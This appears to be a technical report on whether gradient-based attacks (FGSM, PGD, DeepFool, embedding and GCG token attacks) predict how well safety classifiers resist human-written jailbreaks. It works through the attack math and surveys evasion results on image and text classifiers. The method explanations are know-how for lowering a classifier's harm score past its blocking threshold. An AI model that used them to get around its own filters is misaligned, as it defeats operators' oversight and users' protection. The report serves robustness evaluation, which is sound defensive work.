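# Do white-box adversarial attacks predict how well safety classifiers resist human-written jailbreaks?

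## Safety classifiers, two kinds of attack, and what it means for a test to predict

A safety classifier labels text as harmful or acceptable so that a larger system can block the harmful text. Companies that run AI chat assistants use these classifiers alongside the language model that writes the replies, and people who want the blocked material look for wordings that get past both. To estimate how well a classifier will resist such attempts, developers first attack it themselves. Some of their test attacks come from image recognition, where the algorithms FGSM, PGD and DeepFool compute small changes to an image that make a model misclassify it. These algorithms require the model's internal parameters, but people who write jailbreaks can usually only send it text.

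Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that algorithms that needed little computation broke image-recognition defences far more effectively than any person could, and that researchers who later turned to language models brought over the image methods because they treated jailbreaking as the same sort of problem. Elsewhere in computer security, people usually find the best attacks, with software to help them.

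### What a safety classifier receives and returns

Llama Guard, a safety classifier that Meta released in December 2023, takes four inputs: guidelines that number and explain the categories of violation, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation itself, and a description of the output format (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). It returns "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the violated categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is harmless but the answer is criminal planning, so the correct label depends on whose message the classifier has to judge.

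Llama Guard is a language model, so it assigns a probability to every word it might write next. The probability of "unsafe" as the first word can serve as its score. An attacker who wants a harmful text to pass has to push that score below the system's threshold for blocking.

An input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers. An output classifier reads the reply, in some systems while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement at Anthropic, an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together because some replies look harmless on their own. The production system described there also uses a probe, a weighted sum of the protected model's internal numbers, which adds almost no computation. The probe monitors all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and the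 system then combines the two scores.

How hard a safety classifier's job is depends on whether it checks prompts or replies. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports F1 scores for an input classifier and an output classifier of the same size on a benchmark that contains many adversarial prompts. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the harmful items and raises few false alarms. The input classifier scored 95.9 on the prompts, and the output classifier scored 71.9 on the replies. A robustness figure for one position is therefore a poor guide to robustness in the other.

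The language model itself may also contain a classifier. Developers train most chat models to refuse some requests on their own, and Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) hypothesise in *Targeting Alignment* that this training embeds a safety classifier that decides between refusal and compliance. To test this, they took the first layers of a model, attached a small classification head, and trained the head to predict whether the full model would refuse. Across four models, the best of these cut-down versions reached an F1 above 80 with as little as 20% of the architecture. This fits the hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence that a separable part of the model makes the decision, since a trained head might pick up early signs of a refusal that the model settles later.

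Much of the attack literature concerns refusal-trained models or detectors of prompt injection (instructions an outsider plants in material the model will read). Comparatively little concerns separate safety classifiers. An attacker has to get a refusal-trained model to write something harmful, but only has to get a separate classifier to return the wrong label, so results for one may not carry over to the other.

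### The threshold

A classifier's score needs a threshold to become a decision. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tried two schemes with the same filter. The first blocked every prompt with a harm probability of 0.5 or more. The second allowed prompts below 0.3, blocked those at 0.9 or above, and let the model answer the rest before checking its answers.

Lowering the score at which a classifier flags text as harmful catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. The input classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0*, at its released setting, wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones, according to its developers. If a service received 100,000 prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, the classifier would miss 95 harmful prompts and block about 4,260 harmless ones at those rates, so roughly four in five blocked prompts would be harmless.

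Few consumer services could tolerate that, and developers often fix the false-alarm rate first and accept whatever detection rate results. *ReGA* (2025), for example, offers a setting that lets every safe example in its training data pass but slightly lowers the safety standard. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Their production system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for the version Anthropic described in 2025.

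The threshold also affects how far an attacker must lower a prompt's score. If a harmful prompt scores 0.80 and the system blocks at 0.50, the attacker must lower the score by more than 0.30. If the system blocks at 0.75, a little over 0.05 is enough. An attack result therefore applies only to a classifier at a particular threshold, and comparing two classifiers with different false-alarm rates may only show that one blocks more prompts of all kinds, including harmless ones.

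### Embeddings and gradients

A language model works by arithmetic, so it must first turn text into numbers. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers, in a table. Training sets these numbers, and tokens with related uses tend to end up with similar embeddings. The model calculates everything else from the embeddings, including the classifier's final score.

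The calculation is mostly smooth, which makes it possible to work out how much the score would change if one input number rose slightly. The collection of those answers, one for each input number, is the gradient. Take a toy classifier with three input numbers and a gradient of (0.5, −2, 0). Raising the first number by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. Raising the second by 0.01 lowers the score by about 0.02, and the third makes no difference. For an input x and a small change δ, the score s behaves like this:

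s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + ∇s(x) · δ

Here ∇s(x) is the gradient, and the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The gradient shows an attacker how to lower the score, which in the toy case is to raise the second number and lower the first. The software that trains neural networks already computes gradients, and a full gradient takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model, however many input numbers there are.

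For an image, the input numbers are the brightness values of pixels, and changing them slightly still produces an image. For text, they are embeddings, and a slightly changed embedding usually matches no token in the table, so nobody could type it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the discreteness of text among the main challenges for attacks on language systems.

### What the attacker can see

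A white-box attack uses the target's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack only sends inputs and observes outputs. NIST's taxonomy has a broader definition of white-box attacks that includes the training data.

Some attackers fall between the two, with no access to the weights but a score returned with every answer. The score is a considerable advantage because they can estimate the gradient by making many small changes to an input and recording how the score moves. Researchers have not settled on a name for this case. NIST counts it as black-box and calls the attacks "score-based". Nasr and colleagues write "blackbox (with logits)", where a logit is a raw score before its conversion to a probability. *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), calls it "gray-box". This report calls it "score access". Someone using an ordinary chat window has less information,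 since they see only a reply or a refusal, often with no sign of whether a classifier or the model itself refused.

Although real attackers mostly lack white-box access, the usual reason for testing with white-box attacks, which NIST also gives, is to prepare for the worst case. An attacker who has the weights can do everything an attacker without them can do, and more, so a classifier that withstands the first should also withstand the second.

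This is true of attackers, but FGSM is a single procedure that searches one set of altered inputs in one way. A person who has less access but searches differently may find attacks that FGSM misses. Arguing from a good FGSM score to safety against human jailbreaks requires either ignoring that difference or showing that it does not matter in practice.

### Jailbreaks, and the ones people write

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in another "systematization of knowledge" (*SoK*) survey, define a jailbreak formally. The attacker takes a harmful prompt P that the model would normally refuse, transforms it into a new prompt T(P), and sends that instead. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the reply fulfils the intent of P. The judge does not look at T(P), because the transformation may have made the intent unrecognizable. The definition does not limit how much T(P) may differ from P.

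A human-written jailbreak is one that a person composes without using gradients, either as a single prompt or over a whole conversation. Some attacks only partly fit this definition, such as those Xu and colleagues catalogue in which people devise the strategy and a language model does the rewriting.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues note that, for a classifier, a jailbreak is a false negative and refusing a harmless request is a false positive. Jailbreaking a guarded system takes more than a false negative, because the prompt has to pass the input classifier, the model has to comply, the reply has to pass the output classifier, and the output has to be of some use. Cunningham and colleagues count a "high-risk vulnerability" only if one attack answers more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the rubric score of an unprotected model. The people they hired to attack the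 production system found one such vulnerability in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. A single misclassified prompt would be a success in an FGSM test but would not count as a high-risk vulnerability.

The outcome a test is supposed to predict also varies. Hong and colleagues argue that an attack success rate depends on the whole configuration, including the target model, the attack and defence settings, the sample of harmful requests and the judge. Changing the judge's instructions can change the rate even when the replies are identical.

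### Four claims that a score might support

In psychology, a test has predictive validity to the degree that its scores predict a separately measured outcome, called the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe the standard study, in which researchers give the test, measure the criterion independently on the same subjects, and compute the correlation. Here, the subjects are safety classifiers, the test is a gradient-based attack, and the criterion is how often human-written jailbreaks succeed. The study needs a fair number of classifiers, because a correlation can't be computed from one classifier's results.

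Whether a score is valid also depends on what it is used for, a point that *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) applies to safety benchmarks for AI agents. The same attack result can support one conclusion but not another, so it helps to separate four possible conclusions.

1. Existence: the classifier has a flaw. One harmful input that the classifier passes is enough, provided that anyone can check it. No correlation comes into it. What remains open is whether the flaw is one that an attacker could reach by typing.

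2. Rank: classifier A is more robust than classifier B. Here the order on the test has to match the order on the criterion. Results from safety benchmarks in general give some reason for caution. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models, and among those that supposedly measure refusal or safety detection the rank correlations were often near zero or below it. Small samples make matters worse. The strongest adjusted association in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, between an agent benchmark and resistance to jailbreak templates, was 0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97.

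3. Level: attacks will succeed at about a given rate. This requires a known relation between the scale of the test and the scale of the criterion, which is rare. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a drop in a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily halve users' exposure to harm.

4. Guarantee: no attack in a stated set succeeds. Failed attacks cannot establish this, however many there are. It takes a proof that covers the whole set. Methods exist, among them formal verification and randomized smoothing (which evaluates a model's predictions under added noise), but NIST notes that the first is computationally demanding and the second costs accuracy. Even a valid proof says nothing about inputs outside the set.

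Rank and level come apart easily. Here are three imaginary classifiers, with invented numbers:

| Classifier | Success rate of a gradient-based attack | Success rate of human-written jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2% | 61% |
| B | 5% | 74% |
| C | 9% | 88% |

The test ranks the three classifiers correctly, so a buyer who uses it to choose A makes the right choice. But the 2% is off by a factor of thirty as a forecast of how often A will fail. A correlation coefficient would not reveal this error, since the rank correlation in this table is 1.

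FGSM changes an input in one step along the gradient, PGD does so in many small steps, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that flips the label. Each attack yields a number that a developer can report for a classifier. The question is which of the four claims that number supports when the criterion is resistance to human-written jailbreaks.

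## How FGSM, PGD and DeepFool work, and what their scores state

All three algorithms start from an input that the classifier labels correctly and look for a nearby input that it labels wrongly. FGSM and PGD search within a budget ε, while DeepFool has none. The algorithms date from 2014 to 2017 and people still use them. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small comparison designed to be feasible for a student, runs FGSM and PGD to avoid relying on a single attack.

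The L∞ and L2 norms are two ways to measure how near a changed input is to the original. An input is a list of numbers, and so is a change to it. The L∞ norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single number moves. The L2 norm is the change's straight-line length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An L∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker alter every pixel of an image by at most 0.1, so the perturbation set is a box around the original. An L2 budget limits the straight-line length instead, so the set is a ball.

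A classifier small enough to work by hand will serve for all three attacks. It has three input numbers and the score

f(x) = w · x + b, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1

and it calls an input harmful if f is above 0. The input x = (1, 0.5, 2) scores 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, so the classifier calls it harmful, and we suppose that this is correct. The attacker wants to bring the score down to 0. Because f is linear, its gradient is w at every point.

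### FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

where L is the loss, the quantity that training pushes down. The loss is large when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. FGSM takes the gradient of the loss, discards the sizes of its entries, keeps their signs, and moves every input number by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It does this once.

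In the example the correct label is "harmful", so raising the loss means lowering f. FGSM therefore lowers the first number, raises the second and lowers the third. Each unit of ε lowers the score by 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. At ε = 0.4 the altered input is (0.6, 0.9, 1.6) and scores 0.1, so it is still classified as harmful and the attack fails. At ε = 0.5 the altered input is (0.5, 1, 1.5) and scores −0.25, so the attack succeeds.

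No other change inside the box would have lowered the score further, because each of the three numbers already lowers it as much as the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues make this point about logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability. Their logistic regression model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM raised that to 99% with ε = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1.

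The same arithmetic explains why tiny changes can fool image classifiers. FGSM lowers a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any one input stays at ε. If the toy classifier had 3,000 inputs with the same average weight and the same starting score, an ε of about 0.00043 would be enough to fool it, a thousandth of the ε needed with three inputs.

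Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for FGSM to work. At ε = 0.25, FGSM made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. After they trained the same kind of network on FGSM examples, the figure fell to 17.9%.

### PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind and recomputes the gradient before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write a step of size α as

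xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection. If a step moves any number more than ε from its original value, the projection puts that number back at the edge of the box. PGD usually starts from a random point in the box. A thorough tester runs it from several such points and counts the attack as successful if any run succeeds.

On the linear example, PGD starting at x with steps of 0.1 and a budget of 0.4 lowers the score from 1.5 to 1.15, 0.8, 0.45 and then 0.1. A fifth step would move each number 0.5 from its starting value, so the projection brings it back to 0.4 and the score stays at 0.1. With a budget of 0.5, the fifth step is within the limit and the score falls to −0.25. FGSM reached the same final scores, 0.1 and −0.25, with one gradient.

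The extra steps pay off on real networks. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on PGD examples of handwritten digits and then attacked it at ε = 0.3 with increasing effort:

| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Every row under attack uses the same network and budget, so the fall in accuracy from 95.6% to 89.3% comes entirely from searching harder. Forty steps were too few partly because each step moves a pixel by at most 0.01. Together they can move it by at most 0.4, but the box is 0.6 wide, so a run that starts in one corner can't reach the opposite one. The gap was wider on small colour photographs, where accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

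Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that a longer search would find little more. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted to know how far an input lies from the decision boundary, the set of points where the label changes. For a linear classifier there is an exact formula. For any other, DeepFool applies the formula repeatedly:

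1. At the current point, replace f with the linear function that has the same value and gradient there.
2. Compute the smallest change that brings this linear function to 0.
3. Make that change and check the real classifier's label. If it has not flipped, go back to step 1.
4. Add up the changes and enlarge the total by 2%, because the procedure often ends on the boundary and not past it.

The formula in step 2 depends on the norm. For two labels, the changes are

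L2: r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

L∞: r = −f(x) · sign(∇f(x)) / ‖∇f(x)‖₁

The L∞ formula divides by the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. When there are more than two labels, DeepFool calculates the distance to each linearised boundary and moves the input toward the nearest one.

In the example, the L2 norm of w is √5.25, or about 2.291. The smallest change that fools the classifier has length 1.5 / 2.291 = 0.655 and equals (−0.571, 0.286, −0.143). The first number changes most because it has the largest weight. In L∞, the smallest change has size 1.5 / 3.5 = 0.429, and each of the three numbers moves by that amount. Both answers are exact after one round because the classifier is linear.

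Later papers sometimes copy these formulas incorrectly. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a study of image safety classifiers, prints a formula for the L∞ step that divides by the largest entry of the gradient. The largest entry of w is 2, so that formula would move each number by 0.75 when 0.429 is enough. Anyone comparing DeepFool distances across papers has to check which formula the code used.

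To compute a DeepFool score, researchers usually divide the length of the change by the length of the image, then average the result over test images. For GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average of 0.0019, or about one five-hundredth of the image's length. DeepFool typically needed fewer than three rounds. They also state that the method is greedy and does not always find the smallest possible change.

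### Why the three agree on a linear classifier and disagree elsewhere

On the linear example, FGSM starts to succeed once ε reaches 0.429, which is DeepFool's L∞ distance, and PGD ends at the same corner of the box as FGSM. A tester who had DeepFool's L∞ distance for every test input could calculate the FGSM and PGD scores without running either attack. If four correctly labelled inputs had distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 would be 50% under both attacks. The L2 distances would similarly give the score for PGD with an L2 budget.

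This breaks down once the score curves. Suppose that an input is a single number u, which starts at 0, and that the score is

f(u) = 10(u − 0.3)² − 0.1

The score starts at 0.8, falls below 0 between u = 0.2 and u = 0.4, and then rises again. With a budget of 0.5, FGSM moves straight to u = 0.5, where the score is 0.3, and fails. With a budget of 0.3, it reaches a score of −0.1 and succeeds, even though the larger budget allows every input the smaller one does. PGD with the larger budget and steps of 0.15 succeeds at the second step. DeepFool estimates the boundary at 0.133 after one round, 0.187 after two and 0.199 after three, while the actual boundary is at 0.2.

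PGD and DeepFool can miss fooling changes too. If this score also had a narrow dip on the other side, below 0 from u = −0.12 to u = −0.10, the nearest fooling change would be 0.10. DeepFool would still return 0.2, because the gradient at u = 0 doesn't point toward the dip. PGD with a budget of 0.15, starting from the original input, would go right and fail. Each random starting point would have a one in fifteen chance of landing in the dip, so 20 restarts would hit it about three times in four. A tester who used one restart would probably report, wrongly, that the input is robust at ε = 0.15.

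Measurements on real networks show such gaps. On four small networks, DeepFool's average L∞ change was about a third to a half of the ε that FGSM needed. Part of the difference arose because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM a single ε large enough to fool 90% of the dataset, while DeepFool fitted its change to each image. But the choice of attack also affected their conclusions when they trained a network further on FGSM examples and measured its robustness with both attacks as they went. FGSM exaggerated the effect of the training and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass through the data, which DeepFool detected. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD.

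### What a success proves, and what a failure leaves open

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, even if the search was crude, provided that the original label is still correct for the altered input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show a handwritten 1 that looks like a 7 after enlarged DeepFool changes, so a classifier that labels it a 7 is correct.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a failed attack establishes much less than a successful one. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool each try a limited number of points in a set too large to check completely, so a failure means only that those points did not fool the classifier.

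*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two common definitions of robustness. One is the average, over test inputs, of the worst loss that any change within the budget can cause, and the other is the average size of the smallest change that fools the classifier. Both are usually intractable to compute exactly, so testers use attacks to estimate robustness. The robust accuracy and distance they measure are upper bounds on the true values. Robust accuracy comes out too high if an attack misses an input that fools the classifier, and DeepFool's distance comes out too long if it misses a nearer boundary.

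Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured how much published results overstated robustness. They built AutoAttack, which combines two improved versions of PGD with two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and ran it on more than 50 image classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Researchers in that field now treat robust accuracy figures as provisional. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

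Some reported scores can't be true. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that claimed 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, with pixels running from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image one label, which is wrong for every class but one. The paper had tested only with FGSM, which doesn't produce the grey image.

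### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof of the guarantee claim for a given budget. The linear case takes one line. A change of at most ε per number can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) − ε‖w‖₁

At ε = 0.4 the right-hand side is 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1, so every input in the box is still harmful. No other attack could therefore succeed at ε = 0.4 where FGSM failed, but we know this only from the inequality.

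For a curved score, the proof needs a limit on how steep the score can be anywhere in the set. Without its dip, the earlier curve has a slope no steeper than 8 within 0.1 of the starting point, so the score can fall by at most 0.8 there, which is just enough to reach the decision boundary. Hence no change smaller than 0.1 can fool the classifier. The true distance is 0.2, so this certificate is valid but conservative. The dip's steep sides exceed the slope limit, so adding the dip reduces the distance that can be certified, while DeepFool still returns 0.2.

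A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness, and an attack result gives an upper bound. If a tester certifies 40% of inputs at a given perturbation budget, and the model still classifies 70% correctly under an attack at that budget, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 70%. Certificates are hard to obtain for large networks, and their bounds tend to be loose. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with PGD-style training on a standard photograph dataset at large budgets.

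### The three attacks on image safety classifiers

Some safety classifiers look at pictures, and there the attacks apply without any adaptation. Qu and colleagues ran all three on seven of them. Five are conventional image classifiers, including NudeNet, a nudity detector, and SD_Filter, which is built into the image generator Stable Diffusion. The other two are vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which write a sentence about the picture that a separate text classifier then sorts into "safe" or "unsafe". The budget was 0.01 in L∞, or about two and a half of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. FGSM took one step, while PGD and DeepFool had up to 100. Holding DeepFool to a budget departs from the original method, but it allows one measure for all three. Robust accuracy on photographs and other images from the web was as follows:

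| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q16 | 100% | 49.7% | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| MultiHeaded | 100% | 70.7% | 0.1% | 32.1% |
| SD_Filter | 100% | 60.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| NSFW_Detector | 99.9% | 60.3% | 0.1% | 42.3% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 16.3% |

Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, even on classifiers that PGD fooled on nearly every image. Carlini and colleagues explain that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attack is designed to find one.

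A developer who ran only FGSM would put MultiHeaded at 70.7% and rank it well above Q16, but PGD shows that both have almost no robustness at this budget. The order also depends on the attack. SD_Filter ties for second among the five conventional classifiers under FGSM and comes last under DeepFool. In terms of the four claims, these results establish existence for all seven classifiers. They don't support a ranking of the five conventional ones, and any single column would be a poor estimate of the level.

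PGD is weaker than DeepFool against the vision-language models. With the same budget and number of steps, DeepFool reduced LLaVA's robustness to 45.8%, compared with 71.2% under PGD, so a large share of the images on which PGD failed were not robust. The lowest figure in each row is the best available estimate of robustness, and counting an image as robust only if all three attacks failed on it could lower that figure further. Qu and colleagues instead report the average of the four columns, including random noise, which gives NSFW_Detector a robustness of 0.507 even though PGD fooled it on 99.9% of images.

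They conclude that vision-language models are the most robust classifiers. The lowest figures for the two vision-language models are 45.8% and 16.3%, compared with 0.2% or less for the others. I would treat this conclusion cautiously, because these two models are also harder to attack. The attack pushes the model towards a particular answer, but its success depends on how a separate text classifier interprets the model's output. Some of the attack's failures may come from that mismatch.

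Two features of the test limit how well the percentages measure resistance to evasion. The test used only images that the classifier had already labelled correctly, so a classifier with 80% ordinary accuracy and a score of 71.2% here would have a robust accuracy of about 57% over all images. The scores also count harmless images that the attack caused the classifier to label "unsafe", although evading a filter only involves changing "unsafe" to "safe".

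Qu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA on their own labelled images, without adversarial examples, and attacked the fine-tuned model. On held-out images from their dataset, its robust accuracy was 96.0% under FGSM, 92.6% under PGD and 93.6% under DeepFool. The original LLaVA's robust accuracy under DeepFool was 45.8% on web images and 46.9% on AI-generated ones. This large improvement may mean that fewer images can fool the model, or that these attacks have become worse at finding them.

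The researchers also ran a test that needed no gradients. They took 17 unsafe photographs that NSFW_Detector, NudeNet or Q16 had caught and made 153 variations by restyling them as oil paintings or rebuilding them as grids of smaller pictures. The classifiers tended to miss the variations more often as the style got stronger or the grid got finer. Restyling a photograph as an oil painting typically changes many pixels by far more than 0.01, so such variations generally lie outside the box that FGSM, PGD and DeepFool searched, and a certificate for the whole box would not have covered them.

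## What happens when these attacks are moved from images to text

In that image test, every altered input was still a picture that anyone could upload. Text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, because a text classifier receives a list of token numbers, and tokens with consecutive numbers may be unrelated. BERT-tiny, a very small language model, has 30,522 tokens, so each token in a text can have only one of 30,522 embeddings.

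FGSM, PGD and DeepFool all need a gradient, but a token ID has none because there is no token 4,000.5 to move towards. Researchers either attack the embeddings, which produces a result that is not text, or use the gradient with respect to the embeddings to choose among real tokens.

### Perturbing embeddings

For a prompt of n tokens v₁ to vₙ, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the altered input as

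E(v₁) + δ₁; E(v₂) + δ₂; … ; E(vₙ) + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i

where E(v) is the embedding of token v. PGD then runs as it does on an image, with embedding entries in place of pixels. FGSM and DeepFool carry over in the same way.

Some embedding-space attacks don't limit the size of the perturbation. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) left the prompt's embeddings alone and appended one or more extra vectors, which could take any value. They adjusted these vectors until the model began its reply by agreeing to the request. Of the five optimisation methods they tried, signed gradient steps like those of PGD were the most stable.

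An attacker could try to turn the result back into text by replacing each altered vector with the nearest real token, but *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that this consistently failed, because the rounding moved the vectors too far for the attack to still work. If the maximum change allowed, ε, is less than half the distance from a token to its nearest neighbour, rounding always restores the original token, because every point within ε of it is closer to it than to any other token. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) describes a hybrid method that optimises embeddings with an extra penalty term, so that the result converts to real tokens that still work as an attack.

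### Choosing replacement tokens

A toy vocabulary shows why gradients are less reliable for choosing tokens. It has three tokens, with embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0). Suppose that a harmful prompt ends in a filler word, so that replacing this word leaves the request harmful. With the rest of the prompt fixed, let the classifier's harm score depend on the last token's embedding (u, v) as follows:

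s(u, v) = 0.4 + 0.4u² − 0.1v

The system blocks any prompt that scores 0.5 or more. The prompt currently ends in A and scores 0.8. The gradient at A is (0.8, −0.1), and multiplying it by the move from A to another token gives a forecast of how the score will change:

| Replacement | Forecast change | Actual change | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | −1.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

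Going by the gradient, C should be a better replacement for A than B, but C has no effect and B gets the prompt past the filter. The prediction is wrong because the gradient describes the slope at A, and both replacements are far from A.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, appends a suffix of a fixed number of tokens to the prompt. At each step, it uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements in the suffix, then runs the model on a batch of candidates and keeps the best one. PGD instead takes a step in the direction of the gradient without testing alternatives.

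Testing candidates takes a lot of computation. Xhonneux and colleagues found that five steps of GCG, with 512 candidates per step, required 2,565 ordinary runs of the model and five gradient computations, while ten steps of an embedding-space attack required ten of each. A full GCG attack takes hundreds of thousands of runs.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses an older attack of this kind on GPT-2. For each replacement the attack makes, the experiment also tries a random token in the same position. These random tokens are a control that isolates what the gradient contributes, like the random noise in the image test.

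### What a small ball contains

A classifier is robust in an ε-ball around a text's embeddings if it gives every point in the ball the same label as the text. This guarantees that another text gets the same label only if that text's embeddings, compared position by position, also lie inside the ball.

In the toy vocabulary, the straight-line distance from A is 1.41 to B and 2 to C, so a ball of radius 0.1 around A contains neither. The toy classifier is robust within that ball. Its gradient at A has length 0.81, and the score curves upwards, so no change of length 0.1 can lower the score by more than 0.081. Every point in the ball therefore scores at least 0.71, above the threshold of 0.5. PGD would find no successful attack in the ball, and a certificate for it would be valid. Someone who replaces the last word with B still gets past the classifier, because B is outside the ball.

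The budgets used in practice can be even smaller relative to the gaps between tokens. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed bounds on how BERT-tiny behaves when every embedding entry may change by up to 0.001 or 0.002. They also measured the distance from each of the model's 30,522 token embeddings to its nearest neighbour, in the same L∞ norm. The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. The larger budget would have to be 15 times as big to span the smallest distance and about 50 times as big to span the median.

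In one test, Zhang and colleagues used a version of BERT-tiny that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. At ε = 0.002 they certified the label for 95 of 100 reviews, with a calculation that relies partly on a sampled error estimate. Each certificate covers infinitely many points, but the review itself is the only text among them. They state that, like earlier work on verifying such models, they model continuous attacks rather than word substitutions. The 95% figure therefore doesn't show that rewording a review rarely changes its label.

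Other researchers express ε as a fraction of the average length of the model's embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues used 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2 and 0.075 for Zephyr. For Gemma and Phi-3-mini, the paper's text gives 0.1, but its tables list values from 0.05 to 0.3. The convention was still in use in 2026, when *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* trained GPT-2 Small against ten-step PGD with budgets of 5% to 10% of the average embedding length.

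Xhonneux and colleagues give no distances between tokens, so readers can't tell from the budgets alone whether the balls contain any other text. For two embeddings of average length, the distance between them is less than 5% of that length only if the angle between them is under 3 degrees, and less than 10% only if the angle is under 6 degrees. A few near-duplicate tokens might be that close, but most words and their synonyms probably aren't.

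### What a large ball contains

One remedy is to enlarge the ball until it contains other texts. At radius 2, the ball around A contains the whole toy vocabulary. In general, once ε is as large as the greatest distance between any two tokens, the ball around a text contains every text with the same number of tokens.

At this budget, the ball around a harmful text contains every text of the same length, including harmless ones. To be robust on that ball, a classifier would have to label all of them harmful. A classifier that correctly separates harmful from harmless texts therefore cannot be robust at this budget.

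The conflict begins at a much smaller radius. If a harmful prompt and a harmless one differ in a single word, and the two words' embeddings are a distance d apart, then at ε = d/2 the point halfway between the prompts lies in the ε-balls around both. To be robust around both prompts, the classifier would have to call that point both harmful and harmless. If A and C were two such words, the conflict would begin at a radius of 1. *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019) proves a related result for the vectors from which a language model chooses its next word. If one word's vector lies within ε of another's, the model cannot robustly recognise either.

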